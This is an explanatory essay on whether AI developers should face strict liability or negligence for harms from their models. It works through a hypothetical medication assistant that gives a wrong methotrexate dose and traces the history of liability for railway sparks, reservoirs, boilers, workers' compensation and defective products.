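# Strict Liability for Harms from Deployed AI Systems: What the Law of Machine Injuries Suggests for Developers

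## What is strict liability, and who could owe it when an AI system does harm?

Strict liability is a legal rule that requires a person or company to pay for harm it has caused, even without proof that it was careless. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever is legally responsible for a civil wrong. Most tort claims over accidents instead require the injured person to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In most of the United States, a contractor who blasts rock with dynamite is strictly liable for harm from the flying rubble, while a driver who hits a pedestrian is usually liable only if at fault.

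Much of modern strict liability law developed in response to injuries from machines. Steam engines, railways, factories and mass-produced goods injured people who often could not show whose carelessness caused the accident, and in parts of the law the owner or maker came to pay anyway. Lawyers now disagree about whether companies that train AI models should also be liable even when no one can show they were careless. Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor at Yale, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these companies under current US law. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the foundation, but concedes that most scholars who have written on AI and tort want something stricter.

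### What a negligence claim must prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused an injury for which courts award money. The standard jury instruction in California, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), omits duty because judges, not juries, decide it. Under that instruction, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it.

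Duty is seldom disputed when the injury is physical. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company's general duty to take reasonable care toward everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Some claims still fail for lack of a duty. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), a family sued over asbestos that a worker had carried home from the plant. The Arizona court held that the employer owed the public no duty regarding such exposure, so it made no difference how careful the employer had been. Arizona plaintiffs have to establish a duty in every case. By contrast, For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US tort law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow, presumes a duty in all but exceptional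 cases.

To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, judges and juries look at safety statutes, industry standards and expert opinion. They can also weigh the burden of precautions against the risk of harm. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals decision, is the classic statement of that approach. It concerned the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. The barge broke adrift after two workers readjusted its mooring lines, then hit a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody knew it was leaking.

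Had her owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the answer depends on the probability that a barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and barges were constantly moving in and out. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

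Economists treat the opinion as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence, although Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test was somewhat different from the one now taught under his name. The modern version compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the seller of a dosing tool could check every answer against a table of safe doses for $40,000 a year. The check would cut the yearly chance of a serious overdose from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and an overdose would do $5 million of harm. The check would prevent expected harm of 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year, so leaving it out would be negligent. If the check cost $120,000 a year, leaving it out would be reasonable, and a patient who took an overdose would recover nothing on this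 ground.

Even if the seller pays for the cheap check, a 1 per cent chance of an overdose remains, which amounts to an expected $50,000 of harm a year. This is residual harm, the harm that still occurs after all reasonable precautions. Patients bear it under a negligence rule, but the seller must pay for it under strict liability.

To prove causation in negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, not just that a careless company's product was involved. Ramakrishnan explains that if a developer skipped safety tests before releasing a model, someone injured by its advice must also show that the tests would have made a difference, for instance by leading the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard.

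### Four ways of paying without proven fault

Abnormally dangerous activities are the purest case of strict liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from nearby blasting and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off a hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner are liable even if they took reasonable precautions. Under the Restatement (Third), as reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, the activity must pose a foreseeable and grave danger of physical injury even when everyone involved is careful, and it must not be in common usage. Some courts still apply an older version, quoted by Sykes in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (2007), which is a looser list of factors that includes how well the activity suits its location. Shavell, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), argues that the drafters of the first Restatement appear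 to have invented the requirement that the activity be uncommon, and that courts should drop it.

This rule applies to whoever carries on the activity, and seldom to whoever made the dangerous thing. New Mexico's jury instruction *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, published by NMOneSource, makes people who use explosives liable "regardless of the amount of care used", but it does not cover manufacturing, storing or transporting them. The notes to the equivalent Illinois Courts instruction cite a federal ruling that making PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, is not abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe more generally that courts tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control.

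Makers instead face products liability, which applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product. The plaintiff must usually show a defect in manufacture, design or warnings, and can sue any company in the chain of distribution. Much of this law resembles negligence, though lawyers often call it strict. Under one California test for design defects, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The jury then weighs the design's benefits against its risks, as in negligence, but the maker loses unless it proves that the benefits are greater.

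The law is unsettled on whether an AI model is a "product". In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that software was usually not considered a product unless it came inside a physical one. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but Ramakrishnan still regards the question as open.

An employer's liability for employees, or vicarious liability, is strict in a more limited sense. The employer pays for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer hired, trained and supervised, but somebody must still have been at fault. The Second Circuit held a shipping company, the Grace Line, liable because its harbour master was one of the two workers who misjudged the *Anna C*'s mooring lines. If the harbour master had taken reasonable care with the lines, the Grace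 Line would not have been liable.

Under no-fault compensation, a person with a covered injury usually claims set benefits from a fund or insurer instead of suing a defendant. The United States has such a scheme for vaccine injuries. One proposal Ramakrishnan cites, by Jin Yoshikawa, is for universal no-fault social insurance, which would replace most litigation over the AI injuries it covered. The company that caused an injury may contribute a great deal or nothing to a scheme, depending on how legislators raise the money.

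### What strict liability still requires

Strict liability makes a defendant liable without proof of fault, but not for everything that goes wrong. CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, a chapter of an open torts casebook, lists what the plaintiff must still establish: an action by the defendant, causation and harm. Because fault is not at issue, the plaintiff does not have to show that a particular precaution was worth its cost or that it would have prevented the injury. The plaintiff does have to connect the injury to the dangerous activity or, in a products case, to the defect.

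The Restatement (Third), in a section printed in For The Defense, also limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct tortious. For example, a tiger's owner is strictly liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over it while it is asleep.

The Restatement's strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm, so lost money and emotional distress fall outside it. These losses are also hard to recover under negligence, because the duty to guard against them exists only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. Under existing doctrine, the developer would not be liable to the consumer in negligence.

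Strict liability still allows some defences. The Illinois instruction on dangerous activities has an exception for people who knowingly expose themselves to the danger. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), a negligent plaintiff's damages fall in proportion to their share of the responsibility, so someone with a $100,000 loss and 30 per cent of the responsibility recovers $70,000. That instruction covers negligence claims, but many states reduce damages the same way under strict liability.

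### The AI supply chain and a wrong dose

Several companies are often involved between the training of an AI model and the injury it causes. They usually start with a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and which other firms frequently adapt to particular fields, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report*. The developer trains the model and releases it, either by selling access to a copy on its own servers or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. An application builder adds instructions, data and sometimes further training (fine-tuning). The deployer is the business that uses the finished system or offers it to the public. The injured person may be a user or someone who never used the system. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is the developer,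 application builder and deployer of ChatGPT.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A software firm uses it to build a medication assistant, adding its own instructions and a database of drug information, and a pharmacy chain offers the assistant to customers in its app. A patient who has just started methotrexate, which people with arthritis take once a week, asks the assistant how to take her tablets. The reply gives the weekly dose as a daily one. She follows it, and within days she is in hospital with methotrexate poisoning.

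The mistake could have entered at any stage. The model may have made up the schedule, the software firm's database may have had a wrong entry, or the pharmacy chain may have switched off a warning. (If she had asked on her father's behalf, the injured person would be an outsider.) She may well have claims against the pharmacy chain and the software firm, but what would she have to prove against the developer?

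To sue in negligence, she would first have to show that the developer owed her a duty, which should be easy because her injury is physical. She would then have to identify a precaution that the developer unreasonably failed to take, such as testing the model on questions about dosage, and show that it would have prevented the wrong answer. Much of that evidence would be in the developer's files. If the error came from the software firm's careless fine-tuning or bad data, her claim against the developer would be weak. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that negligently fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases, and doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable for the resulting misdiagnosis unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

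If she could persuade a court that releasing general-purpose models is an abnormally dangerous activity, the developer's precautions would not matter to her claim. Only a few companies build the most capable models, which helps her on the "uncommon" part of the test, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. Courts are also lenient towards makers of things already sold, and it is unclear how that leniency would apply to a model that never left the developer's servers. Even if the court agreed with her, she might still lose. Van der Merwe and colleagues are concerned with an AI system that can carry out cyberattacks by itself. If the court classified the activity as abnormally dangerous for that reason, the developer could reply that a wrong dose is a different risk, like the visitor tripping over the tiger.

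Under products liability, the patient would need to show that the model is a product, that the developer distributed it commercially, and that a defect in it caused her injury. Under California's test for design defects, the developer would then have to justify its design. The origin of the error also matters here, because courts have been unwilling to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product.

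An employer's liability would help the patient if she could identify an employee of the developer who was at fault, such as an engineer who ignored a failed test on dosage. The developer could not then escape liability by showing that its managers had supervised the engineer properly. Some scholars would go further and treat the AI system itself like an employee, so that its developer or user pays whenever the system's behaviour would count as a tort in a human being. The patient would then argue that a careful human adviser would never have given her that answer. Ramakrishnan illustrates an oddity in this proposal with a model that wrongly tells someone a mushroom is safe to eat. The model looks negligent if it invented the answer, but it may have been as careful as anyone could ask if it retrieved the answer from a database its developer supplied, even though the person who ate the mushroom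 is equally ill in both cases.

Under a no-fault scheme, she would not need to bring a claim against the developer. She would show that the scheme covered her kind of injury and that the assistant's answer caused it, and she would receive a set benefit, which could well be less than a court would award. Which of the three companies had made the mistake would not matter to her, and it would matter to the companies only if the scheme charged them according to the injuries they caused.

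## How did owners of engines, railways and factories come to pay without fault?

In nineteenth-century Britain and the United States, judges decided whether the owner of a dangerous machine had to pay injured neighbours without proof of fault, and their rulings varied by court and decade. Injured workers usually lost in the same courts. Legislatures eventually gave workers compensation without proof of fault, in Germany from 1884 and in most American states between 1911 and 1920.

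### Sparks from the railway

Steam locomotives threw sparks and red-hot coals onto the land beside the track, and farmers lost crops, barns and woods in the fires. Wilde (2019), in *Railway Sparks*, reconstructs how English courts handled their claims. At first many companies simply paid. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that companies thought it worthwhile to pay people "and keep it quiet". The committee wanted Parliament to make every railway pay for fire damage through a cheap, quick procedure, expecting companies would then adopt any invention that reduced the danger. Parliament did not pass such a law.

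When the Great Western Railway contested a claim over a burnt stack of beans, the court held in *Aldridge v Great Western Railway Co* (1841) that the owner of the beans had to show negligence. But in *Piggot v Eastern Counties Railway Co* (1846), where sparks had burned down farm buildings, the judges treated the fire itself as evidence of negligence that the company had to answer. The company had not fitted a spark arrestor, a wire mesh that caught cinders in the chimney. Railways disliked arrestors because they obstructed the draught and weakened the engine. By the late 1850s, Wilde finds, a farmer who could prove that a locomotive had started the fire would normally win unless the company had fitted an arrestor. In one case over a field of oats, the only witness was a small boy, but the company's barrister could not discredit his evidence and conceded £137 5s.

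In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway Co*, sparks from an engine had destroyed eight acres of woodland in South Wales, although the railway had done everything practicable to make the engine safe. Baron Bramwell, the trial judge, told the jury that it could still find the company negligent. He reasoned that if fires kept breaking out despite every precaution, running the engines was itself blameworthy. In effect, he wanted the railway to pay for harm that its precautions could not prevent.

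A higher court overruled Bramwell in 1860. Chief Justice Cockburn accepted that people who keep dangerous things may have to pay for the harm those things do, even without negligence. But Parliament had authorised this railway to run locomotives, and Cockburn held that a company using such powers with due care was not liable. This rule came from *R v Pease* (1832), a prosecution over locomotives that had frightened horses on a nearby road. The judge in that case had assumed that Parliament weighed the harm to local people against the public benefit when it approved the line. Bramwell thought it absurd to suppose that Parliament had meant to let railways throw lighted coals onto other people's land.

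After *Vaughan*, most farmers had to argue about precautions again, because almost every railway had statutory powers. In *Fremantle v London and North Western Railway* (1861), eminent engineers testified that better locomotive design had made spark arrestors unnecessary. The judge told the jury to weigh the danger of fire against the cost and trouble of the device. Learned Hand used similar reasoning in 1947 when he weighed the cost of manning a barge.

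### A reservoir, a haystack and a traction engine

The best-known English case on strict liability began with a reservoir that John Rylands hired a contractor to build for his steam-powered textile mill. In 1860 the water burst into a disused mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring coal mines, which he had to abandon permanently. Rylands had not been careless himself, and under the law at the time he was not liable for an independent contractor's mistakes. Justice Blackburn nevertheless decided for Fletcher in 1866. He wrote that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

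Oliphant (2014), in *Tort Law, Risk, and Technological Innovation in England*, finds the judges' reasons for adopting such a strict rule hard to recover, but considers it plausible that two recent disasters influenced them. A badly built dam at Holmfirth in Yorkshire collapsed in 1852 and killed 78 people, and at least 238 died when another gave way above Sheffield in 1864. After Holmfirth, Parliament gave companies powers to build reservoirs only if they agreed to compensate the victims of a burst. Rylands needed no such powers because his reservoir was on private land, and the decision gave his neighbours similar protection. Acts of Parliament made reservoir companies strictly liable but shielded most railways.

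Blackburn applied his rule to a locomotive in *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868), where sparks from the engine had burned a haystack and the building that housed it. The 1832 Act that authorised the railway did not mention steam locomotives, so the company had no statutory defence and had to pay without proof of negligence.

In *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam traction engine on a public highway set fire to a haystack. The owner relied on an Act that regulated locomotives on roads, but the Court of Appeal held that the Act did not exempt owners from liability. A farmer whose hay caught fire could therefore recover from the owner of a traction engine without proving fault, but usually had to prove fault to recover from a railway, even if the engines and fires were similar.

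Bramwell, by then an appeal judge, used the case to attack *Pease* and *Vaughan*. He argued that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it causes. If the machine earns too little to cover the damage, he said, it "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed", and if it earns enough, its owner can afford to pay. Suppose an engine earns £100 a year after wages and coal. If it burns £30 of farmers' hay, the owner can pay them and keep £70. If it burns £150 of hay, it does more harm than good, but an owner who does not have to pay will keep running it.

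In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), Bramwell had already given a good reply to the argument that a railway's public benefit excuses the damage it does. He pointed out that the public consists of individuals, so a thing benefits the public only if the gains to some exceed the losses to others, and then the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. His test in *Powell* is cruder because it depends on what the owner earns, and a machine can be worth having even if much of its benefit goes to people who never pay the owner. Wilde describes a different difficulty raised by the economist Ronald Coase, who later argued that a farmer who is sure of compensation has little reason to keep flammable crops away from the track.

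The Railway Fires Act of 1905 made railways pay for fire damage to crops and farmland without proof of fault, but only up to £100 at first. Owners of burnt buildings still had to prove negligence.

### The burst boiler in New York

New York's highest court refused to follow *Rylands* in 1873. Harvey Losee owned buildings next to a paper mill at Schuylerville, according to the New York Supreme Court's earlier opinion in *Losee v. Buchanan*. The mill's steam boiler exploded and landed on his property. A jury found the paper company negligent but cleared two of its directors, and Losee argued that the directors should pay regardless of fault.

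Earl rejected that argument in his opinion in *Losee v. Buchanan*. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, and people who live in a civilised society give up some of their natural rights in return for its benefits. He reasoned that a neighbour whose property is damaged in an unavoidable accident is already compensated, because he shares in the general good and may put a boiler on his own land. Earl also thought it strange to protect buildings better than bodies, since someone injured in a road accident had to prove negligence.

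New York already made companies pay without fault when blasting threw rock onto a neighbour's house, so Earl had to explain why boilers were different. He argued that a blaster throws the rock directly, as the necessary result of the work, whereas nobody running a boiler intends it to land on a neighbour's property. This distinguishes expected harm from accidental harm, but it does not show that the neighbour should bear the loss from an accident. Earl's claim that the neighbour has already been compensated, through the right to install a boiler and a share in the general good, is even weaker. That right is worth little to someone who has no use for a boiler, and everyone else in the state shares in the general good without losing a building.

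Some judges took a middle course. When a boiler on a chartered vessel burst and injured someone, the federal judge Wallace presumed negligence from the explosion. As in *Piggot*, the victim did not have to discover what had gone wrong inside the machine, but the owner could avoid liability by proving that it had taken care.

### Why injured workers usually lost

In the early 1870s, about 1,300 people a year died on Britain's railways. According to Oliphant, more than half of the dead and injured were railway employees, yet few of them appear in the law reports. The first recorded English claim by an injured worker against an employer, *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), failed. The judge warned that allowing it would carry employers' liability "to an alarming extent". Until then, injured workers had relied mainly on poor relief or on a master's duty to keep a disabled servant until the term of employment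 ended. That duty did not protect industrial labourers, whom factories might hire by the day.

A worker who did sue had to prove negligence and then overcome three defences.

The fellow-servant rule barred employees from suing their employer over injuries that a fellow employee had caused. If an employee's carelessness hurt a stranger, the employer had to pay, as the Grace Line did for its harbour master. But if a signalman's mistake crushed a brakeman's hand, the brakeman could recover only from the signalman, who rarely had any money. The U.S. Supreme Court later traced the rule to cases of the 1840s and 1850s. Judges had reasoned that careless colleagues were an ordinary risk of the job, and that wages presumably reflected that risk.

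Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job generally could not sue for a resulting injury, even if the employer's negligence had created the danger. This applied, for example, to someone who saw that a machine had lost its guard and carried on working. If the employer had promised to fix the problem, the worker kept the right to sue for a while.

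Under the rule of contributory negligence, a worker whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident recovered nothing, however small the mistake. Courts now usually reduce the damages instead.

Most disputes ended in a settlement before trial. The economic historian Price Fishback summarises studies by American state commissions, which found that about half the families of workers killed on the job received some payment. The average payment was around a year's income, though a few families won large sums.

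### Trading the lawsuit for a fixed benefit

Legislators first tried to fix the rules for injury lawsuits. Germany's liability law of 1871 made railways pay for deaths and injuries without proof of fault, unless the victim or an outside force was to blame. Victims in factories and mines still had to show that a manager or supervisor had been at fault. Britain's Employers' Liability Act of 1880 limited the fellow-servant rule but did not abolish it.

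Germany moved to no-fault compensation in 1884, with compulsory accident insurance that employers financed through industry associations. Britain followed in 1897 and France in 1898. In the United States, nine states passed general compensation laws in 1911, and most of the others did so by 1920, although Mississippi did not until 1948.

| Law | Who paid | Benefit for a worker with a total disability | Could the worker still sue the employer? |
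|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1884 | Employers' insurance associations | Two-thirds of earnings, after an initial period on sick pay | Only for intentional injury |
| Britain, 1897 | The employer, who could choose to insure | Half of earnings, up to £1 a week | Yes |
| France, 1898 | The employer, who could choose to insure | Two-thirds of earnings if permanent, half if temporary | No, in ordinary cases |
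| Washington State, 1911 | A state fund, from compulsory employer contributions | $20 to $35 a month if permanent, depending on family | Only for intentional injury, and a few other cases |
| New York, law in force from 1914 | The employer, through insurance or proof that it could pay | A share of previous wages | Only if the employer had failed to secure payment |

Britain's compensation law at first covered only railways, factories, mines, quarries, engineering works and building sites, and New York's excluded farm labourers and domestic servants. A British worker guilty of "serious and wilful misconduct" could lose compensation, but ordinary carelessness no longer barred a claim.

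In most of these systems, workers gave up the chance of full damages in return for a smaller payment that did not depend on fault. Suppose ten workers each lose $1,200 in wages through accidents, and three of them can prove negligence. In court, those three recover $1,200 each and the others nothing, for a total of $3,600. A scheme that replaces half of lost wages pays each of the ten $600, for a total of $6,000. This leaves seven workers better off and the three who would have won in court worse off. Courts could also award damages for pain, which these schemes did not cover.

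Many employers supported the change, even though employers in this example pay more in total. Fishback points to their fear of unpredictable juries, some of which had made large awards, and of legislators who might abolish the three defences while leaving damages unlimited. Lawsuits also damaged relations with workers. Employers could recover much of the cost by paying non-union workers lower wages.

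Insurers also favoured workers' compensation. They had sold few accident policies to individual workers because they could not easily tell who was a good risk. Employers were easier to assess, and the new laws gave them a reason to buy insurance. But insurers opposed proposals for state funds, which would have taken the business away from them. Employers and unions fought over the size of benefits, which tended to be higher in states with more unionised industry. Fishback concludes that social reformers mattered less to the passage of the laws than people often suppose, because workers, employers and insurers all expected to gain.

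### Could a state make employers pay without fault?

New York passed a compulsory law for especially dangerous jobs in 1910, modeled on Britain's Act. A state commission had found the old system wasteful and uncertain, and argued that its costs fell on the workers least able to bear them. If employers paid instead, they could include the cost of accidents in their prices and spread it across the community.

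In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1911), New York's highest court struck the law down. Judge Werner admitted that the economic case for it was strong and agreed that the legislature could abolish the fellow-servant rule and contributory negligence. But he held that it could not make an employer who had done nothing wrong pay compensation, because that would be "taking the property of A and giving it to B" without due process of law. He asked why, if the legislature could do this, it could not also order a rich man to share his wealth with a poor neighbour.

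Werner also refused to treat the law as a safety measure, because it did not require employers to run their businesses any differently. The British government, however, had hoped in 1897 that making employers pay would encourage them to prevent accidents.

New York amended its constitution to permit workers' compensation laws and enacted a new one. Jacob White, a night watchman guarding tools and materials for a new railway station, died in an accident at work in September 1914, and his widow Sarah claimed compensation. The railway argued that her claim fell under a federal law for railway workers in interstate commerce, which required proof of negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because guarding building materials was not interstate transport.

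That left the constitutional question, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in Sarah White's favour in *New York Central R. Co. v. White* (1917). The justices held that nobody has a right to keep a particular liability rule unchanged. The statute also gave workers certain payment in exchange for the chance of larger damages, and gave employers a limit on what they owed in exchange for their defences. The Court compared a worker's lost earning power to a broken machine, which the employer would expect to repair as a cost of doing business. It doubted that a state could abolish workers' claims or employers' defences without a reasonable substitute, but did not decide the point.

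On the same day, the justices upheld Washington's law, which went further by requiring every employer in a dangerous industry to contribute to the state fund, even if none of its workers had ever been injured. Contributions varied with the hazard and reached 10 per cent of payroll for gunpowder works. The state could also charge a business more if poor management had made it unusually dangerous.

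### Did judges use fault to protect industry?

The historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that nineteenth-century judges had deliberately helped industry. He said that older law generally made people pay for the harm they caused, and that judges replaced this rule with negligence so that new businesses would face fewer claims. *Losee* fits his account well, as does an 1886 Pennsylvania decision that rejected *Rylands* partly out of concern for the state's coal industry.

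Oliphant considers the theory badly overstated. English judges disagreed with one another, and many came from landowning families that were not fond of factories. Some of the rules that helped employers also predated industrialisation. The spark cases also cast doubt on the theory, because in the 1840s English judges were making it very hard for railways to defend themselves. Parliament may have been different, since Wilde finds that railway interests were well represented there when it debated liability for fires, and that members knew how much the existing law helped the companies.

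*Losee* was also less typical of American law than historians long believed. Shugerman (2000) reviewed state decisions from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia clearly accepted *Rylands*, nine leaned towards it, five wavered and only three consistently rejected it. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which historians had treated as leading opponents, changed their position in the 1890s.

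Shugerman attributes much of the shift to the Johnstown flood of 1889, when a dam failed in Pennsylvania and killed about 2,000 people. The dam held back a lake owned by a club whose members included Andrew Carnegie and Andrew Mellon. A leading law journal soon urged courts to adopt *Rylands*. The timing supports Shugerman for the three states that reversed themselves, but the flood cannot explain why Massachusetts adopted the rule in 1868, or why California did in 1886, after floods of its own. His count also measures whether judges endorsed *Rylands*, not how often injured people recovered money under it. He still thinks American courts subsidised industry at first, although he calls Gary Schwartz's work the most persuasive case against that view.

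Historians also disagree about what came before negligence. Werner believed that when Americans adopted their constitutions, nobody had to pay for an injury without being at fault. The justices in *White* replied that "liability without fault is not a novelty in the law", and correctly pointed to innkeepers, carriers and owners of dangerous animals as examples. In 1785, an English court had described a carrier of goods as a kind of insurer. But strict liability was far from universal. The legal historian Robert Rabin, whom Oliphant cites, argues that negligence mostly replaced a system in which injured people could recover nothing.

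The law did not move steadily towards strict liability afterwards. In *Wing v London General Omnibus Company* (1909), a motor bus going at about five miles an hour skidded on a greasy London road and hit a lamp post, injuring a passenger's foot. She could not prove that anyone had driven badly, so she argued that the bus was a dangerous machine. She lost because the Court of Appeal refused to extend *Rylands* to motor buses, although the owner of a traction engine had been held strictly liable in 1880 for a burnt haystack. With rare exceptions, people injured on English roads still have to prove negligence.

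## Why did makers of products become strictly liable, and where did the law hold back?

Railways, reservoir owners and employers were running the machines that hurt people. A manufacturer had usually sold the machine before the accident, and in the nineteenth century it seldom owed anything to anyone but its customer. Harvey Losee, whose property the Schuylerville boiler landed on, also sued its manufacturer and lost that case too. American courts dropped this protection in 1916 and made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in the 1960s. They later moved back towards negligence in design disputes. Drivers remained liable only for negligence throughout, and most states that had made aircraft owners strictly liable later abandoned that rule.

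### A car wheel and an exploding bottle

Donald MacPherson was driving his new Buick at about eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without testing it. A manufacturer usually owed a duty of care only to its immediate buyer, a requirement lawyers call privity, though there were exceptions for things such as mislabelled poison. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals observed that the immediate buyer, the dealer, was the one person who would almost certainly not use the car. He extended the exceptions to anything likely to endanger life if made carelessly, provided the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again.

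MacPherson still had to prove negligence, and he won because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood. The dissenting chief judge noted that the same supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels, and none had previously been found to have defective wood. If no reasonable test could have found the flaw, MacPherson would have recovered nothing under Cardozo's rule.

In the California Supreme Court case *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a waitress named Gladys Escola was putting bottles into a restaurant's refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut through nerves, muscles and blood vessels. Another employee threw away the pieces, so nobody could examine them. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages (Geistfeld, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*). She sued the bottling company for negligence, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

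Escola could not point to any specific thing the company had done wrong. She relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a malfunction doctrine, meaning a rule that lets an obvious failure count as evidence of negligence or defect. A jury may infer negligence from an accident if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused it and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people take care. The bottle had stood in the restaurant for at least thirty-six hours, but the judges accepted that nobody had damaged it there. An engineer from the glass company testified that it tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, more than nine times the normal pressure, and that its tests were almost infallible. The majority concluded that the bottler had probably either put in too much gas or missed a flaw it could have found. The bottler had evidence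 of its own careful checks, but the jury was free to find it unconvincing.

### Traynor's reasons

Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he thought negligence should no longer matter in such cases. No other judge joined his opinion.

Traynor first argued that responsibility should fall wherever it would most reduce the danger from defective products. A manufacturer, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring. Negligence arguably already gives manufacturers a reason to take sensible precautions, so Traynor's argument is stronger for precautions that an injured customer would never hear about, such as a better way of sorting used bottles.

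Traynor's argument about cost extends to injuries that no precaution would have prevented. An injury can be an "overwhelming misfortune" for one person, but a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. Suppose a bottler sells ten million bottles a year and ten of them hurt someone as badly as Escola was hurt. Paying each victim $2,900 would cost $29,000, or about a third of a cent per bottle. The New York commission on workplace accidents had reasoned in much the same way about employers before 1910. But this reasoning has no obvious limit. A company that makes kitchen knives without defects could also insure its customers against cuts, though Traynor did not suggest that it should.

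Traynor also thought that customers could rarely prove what had gone wrong, because they did not know the manufacturing process, which might well be a trade secret. If a bottler produced evidence of careful inspection, the victim could not refute it or identify the cause of the defect. He believed that mass production had made this worse, because buyers who had once been close enough to the producer to judge the goods for themselves now trusted brand names and advertising.

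Traynor argued that juries were already making bottlers pay, in effect, without fault, because they could infer negligence from an explosion and then disregard the evidence of care. He wanted courts to do this openly. Shops were already strictly liable to their own customers for unsafe goods and could recover the money from the wholesaler or manufacturer, so letting the customer sue the manufacturer directly would save one or two lawsuits. He limited the rule to products in normal use and to injuries that the victim could trace to the product's condition when it reached the market.

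### From warranty to strict liability

Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth in May 1955 as a Mother's Day present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, with 468 miles on the car, she was driving at about 20 miles an hour when she heard something crack. The steering wheel spun and the car hit a brick wall. The crash did so much damage that nobody could tell which part had failed, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims for lack of evidence.

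The New Jersey Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for the Henningsens in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960). It held that a new car comes with an implied warranty, a promise the law reads into the sale, that the car is reasonably suitable for use. Chrysler owed this warranty to the eventual owner, even though it had sold the car to a dealer. The small print on the order form offered only to replace defective parts, for 90 days or 4,000 miles, if the buyer paid to send them to the factory. The court refused to let Chrysler use that clause to avoid paying for injuries.

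Warranty was an awkward basis for such claims, because it came with rules designed for merchants. William Greenman was shaping wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the piece flew out and struck his forehead. He notified the manufacturer ten and a half months later, and it argued that the delay barred his warranty claim under the sales statute. In the California Supreme Court's *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), Traynor upheld a $65,000 verdict, this time writing for a unanimous court. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. He cited decisions about a vaccine, a surgical pin, hair dye and a skirt to show how far courts had already gone beyond food.

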